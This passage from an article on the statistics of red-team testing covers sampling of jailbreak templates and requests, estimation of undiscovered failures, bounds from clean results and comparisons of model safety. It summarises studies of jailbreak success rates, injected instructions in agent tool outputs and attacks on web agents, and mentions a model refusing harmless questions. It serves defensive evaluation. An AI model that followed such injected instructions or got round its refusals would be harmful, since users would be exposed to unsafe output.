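Generalizability theory turns this reasoning into a two-step procedure. In the first step, called a G-study, a tester runs a small pilot in which every request appears in every template, and estimates the variance from each source. In the second, called a D-study, the tester puts those estimates into the error formula to predict the standard error of larger designs.

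The raw spread of template rates overstates the template variance, because each rate comes from a limited number of responses. The correction is

template variance = variance of the observed template rates − remaining variance/N

Suppose a pilot uses ten templates and 50 requests, and the ten success rates have a standard deviation of seven points, or a variance of 0.0049. If the remaining variance is 0.1175, it contributes 0.1175/50 = 0.00235 to that figure. Subtracting this contribution leaves a template variance of about 0.0025, or a standard deviation of about five points. Keeping the template error below two points then takes seven templates, but a tester who used the uncorrected seven points would plan for 13.

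Even ten templates give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. In this pilot, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 12 points, so the tester might need anywhere from one to 35 templates. It is safer to plan for a standard deviation above the estimate and to recalculate after the main test.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through the procedure with simulated ratings of 120 texts written by language learners. Three language models rate each text five times with each of four versions of the instructions. The estimated variance between the versions is 0.053, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996, which is too wide for planning. The tutorial recommends six to ten paraphrases that experts have checked.

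In a simulation, repeated ratings that use one version of the instructions and one model agree closely, with coefficients from 0.91 to 0.94, but this overstates how dependable the scores are. The reliability of a single rating is 0.74 when the analysis counts the choice of version and model as sources of error. Five repeats raise it to 0.78, while one rating with each of the four versions raises it to 0.84 with fewer calls. The author chose the simulation's variances, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real language models.

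The tutorial aims to tell good texts from bad ones, so it treats variation between texts as signal. In red teaming, an average ASR summarises many requests, so variation between requests is a source of error unless the tester only wants to know about those particular requests. The coefficient of 0.74 is for ranking, which is unaffected when a version lowers every score equally. The coefficient for the actual level of a score, which is what an ASR measures, is 0.67.

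Messing uses the same approach to allocate calls across several kinds of evaluation. For MMLU, the pilot showed that questions contributed far more error than prompts, so the plan was to use all 200 questions before adding prompts. With large budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt. A red team might need to add templates first, because attack templates can differ far more than the four MMLU prompts did.

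### A small prompt effect that concerns the judge

Messing finds that in data from AILuminate, the choice of judge model accounts for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated safety rate, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Messing concludes that adding judges would improve the estimate more than adding prompts or test items. This result could easily lead a red team to use too few templates.

The prompts that varied in this analysis were the judges' instructions. Messing collected four models' responses to 36 published AILuminate prompts and had three judges rate the resulting 141 prompt-response pairs under different instructions. The text sent to the target models never changed, so the analysis could not measure the effect of attack wording and gives no reason to use fewer attack templates.

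Even for judges, the small figure covers only the part of the wording effect that all three judges share. Combinations of wording and judge account for another 12.4%, meaning that some wordings make one judge stricter but affect the others differently. Xinran Zhang's test of twelve judge prompts used only one judge, so it could not average out these differences.

Messing's predictions for these data also show quickly diminishing returns. Three judges with three sets of instructions would lower the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, but would take nine times as many calls. Five sets of instructions and eight repeats would lower it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

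### These requests or all requests like them

The request term in the error formula depends on what the tester wants to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of test items) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar items). The study evaluated 22 leading models on three ability benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the second comparison adds uncertainty about the choice of questions.

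In the hypothetical example, limiting the claim to the requests tested in one benchmark removes the request term and lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 1.9 points with ten templates and from 3.2 to 1.6 with 20. With one template, the standard error falls only from 5.2 to 5.1, so limiting the claim does little to make a single-template test more precise.

Keller and colleagues write about questions, but the same choice applies to templates. A tester can report how a model responded to ten particular templates, which involves no template error, or how it would respond to templates of that kind, which does. Many reports give results for particular templates and then describe the model as resistant to jailbreaks, a claim that also covers untested templates.

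Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for such analyses. These models estimate the same sources of variation, but on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. This scale suits success rates near zero, which have much more room to rise than to fall. It also changes how much wording appears to matter. When Messing reanalysed the MMLU data on this scale, the share of variance from prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

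The NIST summary also shows why a pilot needs to measure more than an average. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On one task, their results varied less within each question than between questions, while on the other the reverse was true. Two red-team tests with the same ASR may also differ this way, in which case they would need different numbers of requests and templates.

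### Estimating 100 templates from a few calls

Running 1,000 requests in each of 100 templates takes 100,000 calls. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval for ability benchmarks. It estimates the results from a small share of the combinations, using a method from educational testing, where examiners can estimate how pupils would do on questions they never saw.

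PromptEval chooses combinations so that each template and each question appears about equally often. In its simplest version, it then gives every template a strength θ and every question a difficulty β, and assumes that

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(β − θ))

In red teaming, a successful attack would take the place of a correct answer. If a request succeeds 20% of the time in one template, using a template with a strength 0.5 higher would raise that to 29%. For a harder request that succeeds 5% of the time in the first template, the same difference would raise the rate to 8%. PromptEval fits the strengths and difficulties to the observed results, predicts the missing results, and combines the observed and predicted results to estimate a rate for each template. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so results from one template can help estimate the rates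 for others with similar wording.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, with 100 templates for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across all 100 templates with as many model calls as two full runs of a single template. For each subject, 200 responses, less than 1% of all combinations of template and question, were often enough to estimate central values such as the median. Scores for the best and worst templates were harder to estimate.

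A tester who wants only the average does not need PromptEval. In the invented case, sending 1,000 different requests across 100 templates, ten per template, would give a standard error of 1.4 points. PromptEval is more useful for estimating how widely the templates vary. With ten responses per template, the observed template rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, although the true standard deviation is five.

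Maia Polo and colleagues also applied the method to 100 versions of a judge's instructions, using about 2% of the possible ratings. The ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of the versions. That test was about general response quality, and attack templates add two difficulties.

When successes are rare, a small sample provides little information. At an ASR of 2%, 200 calls across 100 templates would produce about four successes. The simple version also assumes that if one request is harder than another in one template, it is harder in all of them. Templates A and B in the earlier grid break this assumption, since each succeeds on a request that fails in the other. Estimated averages can still be fairly accurate when this happens, because errors in individual predictions partly cancel out, but an any-success rate calculated from the predictions could be badly wrong. A red team could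 check the predictions by running a few templates in full and comparing the results.

### When a running average levels off

Some red-team studies use a looser test of stability. They plot the success rate as results accumulate and treat the rate as reliable once the line flattens.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, checked whether the average failure rate stabilized in an automated system where one model writes attacks and a judge's verdicts guide the next ones. GPT-5.5 wrote attacks on Kimi K2.6 in seven runs, each with a different judge. The failure rate averaged over the runs was 57.73% after 225 cases and 57.83% after 285, and they conclude that the estimates had become stable.

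A running average levels off even when it is still imprecise, because each new case makes up a smaller share of the total. The last 15 cases were only 5% of the 285, so if their failure rate had been 20 points higher than in the earlier cases, the overall rate would have risen by only about one point. The rates in the individual runs moved by 0.7 to 1.5 points over the last 60 cases. If the cases were independent, chance alone would typically change a rate near 58% by about 1.5 points over those 60 cases, and the rate's standard error after 285 cases would still be almost three points.

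The larger problem is that a rate that has levelled off describes only one set-up. The seven runs levelled off at rates from 27.7% to 77.0%, depending on the judge. In a wider comparison on the same target model, the average rate was 57.8% when GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks and between 12.7% and 25.8% for the six other attack writers. More cases from GPT-5.5 would not have revealed this difference, just as more requests with one template cannot show how results would change with another. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates measure what the search finds, not how common failures are in normal use.

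Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, went further by repeating a whole evaluation. Their system adapts attacks on web agents, AI models that operate websites for a user. The running ASR became much steadier after about 75 attempts per website, which they suggest as a practical minimum. They also note that a steady average within one run does not show that another run would give the same result.

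Three complete runs on Qwen3-VL, each with 100 attempts on each of nine websites, gave ASRs of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. The standard deviation of 1.8 points is small compared with the differences between some models, but large compared with the benefit of adaptation on Qwen3-VL. In the main comparison, the adaptive attacker scored 14.6% and one that chose attacks at random scored 11.6%. If Huang and colleagues had used the third run instead, the adaptive attacker would have looked slightly worse than random choice.

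Repeating an evaluation is a much better test than looking for a flat line, but it measures only the effect of what changes between runs. Huang and colleagues kept the websites, the schedule of tasks and the set of five attack types the same. One type, malicious text added to the user's own instruction, succeeded 32.5% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with an average ASR of 9.7% over all the attacks. Changing how often the attacker used each type could therefore move the average by far more than 1.8 points.

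### Templates are rarely a random sample

The main objection to these calculations is that they assume templates are sampled at random from a defined population. Red teams usually collect templates from papers, websites and colleagues, and prefer those that work. Maple and colleagues, for example, kept only the most successful settings of each attack. This is sensible for testing strong attacks, but the resulting average describes tuned attacks, and adding more of them would not make it an estimate for typical ones.

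The standard error does not include this selection bias. Suppose the chosen templates succeed six points more often on average than those attackers use, and success rates vary across templates with a standard deviation of five points. With ten templates, the typical total error from templates is √(1.6² + 6²), or 6.2 points. With 100 templates, it is still 6.0. The chosen templates can also succeed less often than those attackers use, because developers may have trained their models against well-known templates. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, and they suggest as one reason that newer models resist old attacks better.

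Templates from the same source may also resemble each other, so they can provide less information than the same number of independent templates. Suppose the template variance of 0.0025 consists of 0.0020 between families of attacks and 0.0005 between versions within a family. Twenty templates from 20 families then have a template error of 1.1 points. Twenty templates from only four families have an error of 2.3 points, hardly better than the 2.5 points from using one template from each of those four families. Generating dozens of paraphrases of the same few attacks therefore requires many more calls but adds little information about other attacks.

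It can also be unclear which templates belong to the population. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the same task and answer format, and excluded a fifth MMLU prompt because it did not ask for a letter and many answers were cut off. Including it, with the cut-off answers marked wrong, would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Leaving out a faulty exam prompt is easy to justify, but attack templates often change the task on purpose, so red teams have no equally clear rule. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that paraphrases that change the rating criteria exaggerate the variance, while near-identical ones hide it. A red team could therefore make its average look very stable just by choosing similar templates.

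The best remedy is to define the population of templates before testing. The population could be a dated list of public templates that meet stated criteria, like CAISI's pool of 30 public jailbreaks. A tester who runs the whole list has no template error for claims about that list. One who draws ten of the 30 at random can multiply the template error by √(1 − 10/30), which lowers it from 1.6 to 1.3 points in the invented case. For attacks with adjustable settings, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends testing as many variants as the computing budget allows and reporting how much the results vary.

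A tester can also divide the population of templates by type of attack, draw some from each type, and weight the results. MLCommons' classification, which has 17 mechanisms of attack, would be a reasonable starting point. However, its figures for how common each mechanism is come from the material used to build it, so they may not match how often attackers use each one. Reporting a separate rate for each type would let readers apply their own weights.

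If no such list exists, the formula still shows how much the average would change with other templates chosen in the same way. The result is a minimum for the uncertainty because it leaves out any difference between how the tester chooses templates and how an attacker would.

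## How many templates it takes to find a model's failures

As templates are added, the average success rate stabilizes, while the any-success rate (the share of requests on which at least one template succeeds) can only rise or stay the same. The hundredth template makes up only 1% of the average, but if it succeeds on a request on which the other 99 failed, the any-success rate counts that request as a full success. The number of templates needed to find a model's failures therefore depends on the failures that are hardest to trigger.

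### Failures that few templates trigger

Suppose a request succeeds with a fraction q of the templates in some population. The chance that it succeeds with none of K randomly chosen templates is (1 − q)^K, so a tester needs about 3/q templates to have a 95% chance of finding the model's failure.

| Templates that succeed on the request | Templates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
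| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

Some models have many failures that only a few wordings trigger. In Addepalli and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, 29% of the requests succeeded with only one to nine of their 1,000 paraphrases. A tester who tried 100 randomly chosen paraphrases of any of these requests would have at least a 38% chance of missing the failure.

### How quickly five wordings find the failures

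Zhou and colleagues calculated how many failing requests a tester would miss by using fewer than the study's five surface forms. They counted a request as failing if it drew harmful content in at least one form, then calculated the share of failing requests that each subset of the forms would find. The table shows the averages over their five models.

| Forms tested | Failing requests found | Gain from the last form |
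|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | |
| 2 | 73% | 20 points |
| 3 | 85% | 12 points |
| 4 | 93% | 8 points |
| 5 | 100% | 7 points |

A single form found between 37% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 68% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the failing requests. Zhou and colleagues advise testers to plan on using about three forms, but they also warn that the curve describes only these five forms and is not a guideline for sampling. The warning deserves more weight than the advice, because the curve reaches 100% at the fifth form by definition, even if 50 more forms would have doubled the number of failures.

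The last step of the curve suggests that the five forms missed some failures. Leaving out one form loses only the requests that failed in that form and no other. The average loss is 7% of the failing requests, so about 5 × 7% = 35% of them failed in exactly one form. (Because the 7% is rounded, the true figure could be from about 32% to 38%.) Zhou and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their figures. Since about a third of the failing requests failed in only one of the five forms, other requests would probably have failed in forms that nobody tried.

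*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found failures to be even more isolated in a test of basic reliability that runs four similar prompts six times each for every task. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the tasks with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. By the same arithmetic, a test with three of the four prompts would miss 15% to 21% of the failing tasks.

How many failures there are to find also depends on the requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested requests that could serve either harmful or harmless purposes, with five paraphrases of each. On average, models responded safely to all five paraphrases for 53.24% of the requests and failed on at least one paraphrase for the rest.

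### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a site on several days and want to know how many species they missed. They probably missed few if they saw every species many times, but if they saw many species only once, they probably missed others that are similarly rare. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) compares 20 ways to estimate the total number of species, many of which rely mainly on the species seen once or twice.

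One common method, Chao2, needs only a record of which species were present in which sample. Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory statistics meet big data*, give the formula as

estimated total = S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

where T is the number of samples, S is the number of species seen, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers seen in exactly one and exactly two samples. A red team can use the same formula, with templates or surface forms as the samples and failing requests as the species.

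Zhou and colleagues' curve can be used to estimate roughly how many failures all five forms missed. Of every 100 requests that failed in at least one form, about 35 failed in exactly one. Leaving out two forms misses 15 of the 100 on average. The chance of missing a request is 0.4 if it failed in one form and 0.1 if it failed in two. If Q₂ is the number that failed in exactly two forms, then 15 = 0.4 × 35 + 0.1 × Q₂, so Q₂ is about 10. The estimated total is then 100 + 0.8 × 35²/20, or 149, which means three forms would have found 57% of the failures instead of 85%.

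This estimate is very uncertain. Rounding in the published percentages alone allows any Q₂ from 0 to 25, and therefore any total from about 117 upward. A tester with the individual results could count Q₁ and Q₂ exactly for each model.

The method also needs the next sample to be comparable to those already taken. For example, testing more paraphrases will not reveal which requests succeed through role-play. Zhou and colleagues' forms are only partly comparable, since three came from the same translation software. On DeepSeek-V3, leaving out the indirect questions would have lost just one of 93 failing requests, far less than the average loss of 7%. Even with comparable samples, simple estimators tend to underestimate the total number of species when there are many rare ones and the sample is small, as Schmitz and Rahmann found in simulations.

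Judge errors, by contrast, inflate the estimate, because a safe response wrongly marked as a failure often looks like a failure seen only once. Khalighifar and colleagues simulated a similar problem by adding ten false species, each a million times rarer than the real ones, to a community of 100. The estimates first settled at 100, then rose in very large samples. Those samples included every real species many times, so the only rare sightings left were errors.

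In Zhou and colleagues' study, models failed on an average of about 76 requests each, about 27 of them in only one form. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses would create about 15 such cases. Testers should therefore check by hand any failure that appears in only one form before they estimate the total number of failures.

### When to stop looking

A tester may only want to know how likely the next attempt is to reveal something new. The Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, gives this chance as f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. If 100 sightings include five species seen once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 5%.

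Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply this estimator to software testing in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. The estimator is conservative only on average, though they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of runs. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs to add a margin to the estimate.

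They also point out that the meaning of the number depends on who or what does the sampling. An estimate based on user reports applies to users, and one based on an automated tool's inputs applies to that tool. Similarly, a red team that draws templates from published papers is estimating what the next published template would find.

Testers often check their results as they go and stop when the estimate looks low enough, which makes them more likely to stop when it is low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a new type of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the tester checks. They tried it on records of coding agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 types. At most 21% of the sessions contained a failure,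 but it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10%.

The guarantee requires sessions drawn at random from the system's expected use, or from a distribution with a known relation to that use. Developers can approximate expected use with past user sessions. Red teams rarely know how often attackers use each template, so they could apply the method to a defined list of attacks but not to attacks in general.

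### What a clean result is worth

If a test finds no failures, then no failure was seen exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what such a result establishes. If a model fails on each of n independent trials with probability p, the chance of finding no failures is again (1 − p)^n. For the 520 requests in AdvBench, that chance is 0.5% if the failure rate is one in 100, but 59% if it is one in 1,000. Finding no failures on all 520 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174.

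Kaur also measures how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs, by comparing a model that fails at rate p with one that fails half as often. The result multiplies the odds in favour of the worse model by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 trials and p = 1%, the odds of the worse model fall by a factor of about 14. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds should still give the worse model a 44% chance. The table shows how many clean trials each kind of evidence requires.

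| Evidence from a clean result | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can provide good evidence that a model doesn't have common failures, but are far too small to do the same for rare ones. Clean results are therefore worth something, but a reproduced failure is more conclusive because it proves that the model can produce the harmful output.

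### Near-identical templates add little evidence

The trial counts assume independent trials, but several versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians adjust for such groups with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of results, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. Kaur applies the formula to families of similar prompts and to repeated responses to one prompt. With ten results per group and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is a little more than half of n.

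Zhou and colleagues' curve provides a rough estimate of ρ for reworded requests. Testing one form of each request found 53% of the failing requests and testing two found 73%, so any two forms shared 53 + 53 − 73 = 33% on average. A request that failed in one form therefore failed in another 33/53, or 62%, of the time, compared with an average failure rate of 11%. This implies a ρ of (0.62 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11), or nearly 0.6. ρ would probably be higher for near-identical templates, since they differ less than a translation and an indirect question do.

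Suppose a tester inserts 50 requests into 20 near-identical templates, and none of the 1,000 prompts succeeds. If ρ is 0.6, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 81. That is fewer than the 138 trials needed to halve the odds for a failure rate of 1%.

Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only a rough guide and recommends calculating the upper bound with a method that models the groups directly, such as a beta-binomial model. In this example, that model gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.1%, while treating the prompts as independent gives 0.3%. Using ten times as many near-identical templates would lower the 2.1% bound only to about 1.4%, while using ten times as many requests with the original 20 templates would lower it to 0.2%.

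A tester cannot estimate ρ from a test in which no attack succeeds, because the results don't vary. They have to estimate it from another model's results or assume a cautiously high value.

### Reporting a clean result

Kaur proposes a form for reporting clean results. The table lists its main fields, filled in for the 1,000 prompts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm category and threat model | named by the tester |
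| Trial unit | one prompt |
| Trials and successes | 1,000 and 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation within groups (ρ) | 0.6, assumed |
| Effective sample size | 81 |
| Upper bound, prompts treated as independent | 0.3% |
| Upper bound, adjusted for groups | 2.1% |
| Success rate on a model known to be unsafe | to be measured |
| Success rate on an acceptably safe model | to be measured or bounded |
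| Claim supported | an upper bound only |

The templates' success rates on other models are easy to overlook, but they are needed to interpret the result on the target model. If the templates also fail on a model known to be unsafe, perhaps because they are badly written, their failure on the target is no evidence of safety. A high success rate on the target doesn't help distinguish unsafe models from acceptably safe ones if the templates succeed on nearly every model.

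The trial unit matters because a report can mix two units, such as prompts and responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts, but the model had given five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of failures and trials, and none with the information needed to adjust for correlation.

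### What a fixed list leaves out

Testing a fixed list of templates understates what an attacker can find by adapting each prompt to the model's last response. But if none of them succeeds, the result can still support the claim that the success rate for prompts drawn in the same way is below a stated bound.

That limit to similar prompts can matter a great deal. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) sent 200 HarmBench requests in English to Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, and none succeeded. If the requests are independent, this gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the success rate. But when they sent translated versions, some with different details filled in, the average success rate was 13.7%. Adding more English requests would not have revealed this. For Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate instead fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% with the translated versions.

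Testers may also shorten a list by keeping the templates that worked best on an earlier model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the best template for one model carries over to another, using 150 small models and 91 templates. When two models shared the same initial training and differed only in the order of examples in later training, they had the same best template in 67% of pairs. When the initial training used the same data but a different random seed, the share fell to 27%.

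A larger selection of prompts transferred between models much better. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of 3,212 jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model, whose initial training used the same data but a different random seed. The second model complied only about 7% less often than the first. A tester who has to shorten a list should therefore keep a broad group of effective prompts rather than the single best template.

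## Comparing models tested on templates

People often use red-team results to decide which of two models is safer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for instance, introduced a public index that compares models partly by how well their refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Such a comparison requires attack success rates that are precise and measure the same thing, a judge that is equally accurate on both models, and a margin of error that accounts for templates that happen to work better against one model than the other.

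### The error of a difference

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 requests to two invented models in each of eight templates, with these success rates:

| Template | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 20% | 12 points |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 9 points |
| 4 | 10% | 12% | −2 points |
| 5 | 19% | 12% | 7 points |
| 6 | 41% | 27% | 14 points |
| 7 | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
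| 8 | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| Average | 19% | 13% | 6 points |

Across the templates, the standard deviation is 12.7 points for model A's rates and 7.8 for model B's, but only 5.5 for the gap between them. Template 6, for example, is strong against both models, so subtracting one rate from the other removes most of its effect. The gap still varies because some templates work better on one model than their general strength would predict. Using the same templates for both models does not cancel this interaction between template and model.

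Each model has its own interaction with every template, so over T shared templates

template part of the variance of the difference = 2 × interaction variance / T

The table implies that the interaction has a standard deviation of about 4 points per model. The template part of the standard error is then √(2 × 4²) = 5.7 points with one template and 2.0 points with eight. A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so a test with one template could not distinguish a real gap of 10 points from no gap.

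The error in comparing two models is much larger if each is tested on a different template. If the general strength of templates has a standard deviation of 10 points, using different templates adds an error of √(2 × 10²) = 14.1 points. Testing both models on the same template removes this added error.

Published results show both large and small interactions between template and model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested an attack in which another model rewrites each request over several rounds, following one of three instruction templates. After three rounds, the success rates were 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral 7B and 61%, 64% and 75% on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Success rates on the same model differed by up to 16 points between templates, but with the same template, the rate was always 6 to 9 points lower on Mistral than on Qwen. If Mistral had been tested with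 the third template and Qwen with the first, the rate would have been 8 points higher on Mistral, making it look less safe than Qwen.

The same paper tested an attack that encodes the request and has adjustable settings. With one setting at its most effective level, the gap between Mistral and Qwen ranged from 10 to 47 points across six values of the other. Allowing for sampling noise, these six gaps imply an interaction of about 10 points per model. The assumption of 4 points may therefore be too low for some attacks, although six settings of one attack are a small sample.

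An interaction between the model and the attack's position can change a ranking even when the attack text is identical. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) placed the same malicious instruction in the output of an AI agent's tool or in the tool's description. The position changed the order of the models more than it changed overall attack success. Ranking the models by the worse of the two results, instead of by tool output alone, reversed the order of 15 of the 78 pairs. Format effects on ordinary benchmarks also correlate only weakly between models, and scaffolds lower some models' safety scores while raising others'.

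A large enough gap between models can be informative even if it comes from one technique. CAISI found an 86-point gap between DeepSeek's most secure model and US reference models using a single jailbreaking technique. Even with a model-template interaction of 20 points per model, the margin of error from the choice of template would be about 55 points, so the direction of the result would probably hold for similar techniques. A 10-point gap from one technique would be weak evidence of a difference between models.

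### What more requests can buy

A tester who cannot distinguish two models may try to solve the problem by adding requests. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out how far this helps on benchmarks where a language model scores the quality of responses. The smallest detectable difference between two systems is

1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

and the error variance has four parts:

- system–item variance / number of items
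- system–judge variance / number of judges
- system–item–judge variance / (items × judges)
- remaining variance / (items × judges × repeats)

The system–judge variance measures how much judges disagree about particular systems, for example because one judge scores one model higher for its style. It is not divided by the number of items, so with a single judge it sets a floor on the error that adding items cannot lower.

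Anand measured these variances by having nine judges score 14 models, each in three prompt configurations, on a scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, the smallest difference detectable with one judge was 0.63 points using 30 questions and 0.54 using all 80. All 17 published improvements that Anand found on MT-Bench were smaller than 0.54 points.

Adding more items raises reliability with one judge only up to a limit, which depends on the judges and on how they score. For MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.80 across the six current ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, the limit was 0.99 in a smaller test on other items, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Red teams cannot simply switch to comparing pairs, because they usually ask whether an attack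 succeeded, not which response is better.

Anand did not study attacks, but the algebra also applies to templates. With an unlimited number of requests, the smallest detectable gap between two models would be:

| Shared templates | Interaction of 4 points | Interaction of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 points | 27.7 points |
| 4 | 5.5 points | 13.9 points |
| 8 | 3.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 16 | 2.8 points | 6.9 points |
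| 32 | 2.0 points | 4.9 points |

The term "smallest detectable difference" slightly overstates what a test can detect, because a true gap of exactly that size will be statistically significant only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many templates. If a red team uses a language model as its judge, the error also includes a system–judge term, which adding templates does not reduce.

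### Comparable estimands and valid measurement

Comparing two rates is not useful, however precise they are, if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are comparable and that comparing them would support the claim. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

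The first condition usually requires testing both models with the same requests, attacker resources, success criterion and counting rule. A difference in one of these can be hard to notice. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran most attacks on the same 7,826 requests, but its tests of Fable 5.1 used a different attacker model from its earlier tests. A lower attack success rate for Fable 5.1 could therefore mean that the model is safer or that the attacker was weaker.

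Even when models are tested on the same prompts, the results can be used to support the wrong claim. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that adding jailbreaks substantially changed the safety ranking of models. Llama models that had seemed robust to plain requests failed more often under attack, by factors ranging from several times to orders of magnitude, while Claude models sometimes failed less often. Both rankings can be correct, since one applies to users who ask directly and the other to attackers who use jailbreaks.

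The second condition fails if the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the order. In the same study, a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely made on other models.

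Clear differences between models can still show up when the judge is imperfect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* ranked six models under each of its twelve judge wordings. The average Kendall's τ between rankings was 0.89, where 1 means identical order, so switching from one wording to another reversed fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models on average. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and only the four in the middle changed order.

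The barely harmful requests in Chu and colleagues' study can also distort comparisons between models. Vicuna answered 52% of the plain requests and Llama 2 answered 31%, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some of these requests were for things like tips on using dating apps. Part of the 21-point gap may therefore reflect Llama 2's greater reluctance to answer harmless questions.

### The MLCommons benchmark as a comparison

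The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 meets several of these requirements. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same 264 requests, both in plain form and under attack, and used the same judging procedure throughout. They report results for eleven of the twelve attacks because the judge could not reliably score responses to the twelfth.

Their main measure for each model is the Resilience Gap:

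Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Across all the models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. That average describes few of the models well. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so if all eight models count equally, the average for the five larger ones must be close to zero.

Models with smaller gaps are not necessarily safer. Suppose one model gives unsafe responses to 2% of plain requests and 12% under attack, and another to 20% and 18%. The second has a gap of −2 points, compared with 10 for the first, but is less safe in both conditions. MLCommons bases its grades on the unsafe rate under attack and reports the gap separately. Its results by hazard, averaged over the models, illustrate the difference:

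| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Violent crimes had the largest gap of the eleven hazards but one of the lowest unsafe rates under attack. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks can overcome the most refusals in categories where models refuse plain requests most often. The judge may also have contributed, since the rates under attack would move closer together if it wrongly flagged a similar share of responses to attacks in every category.

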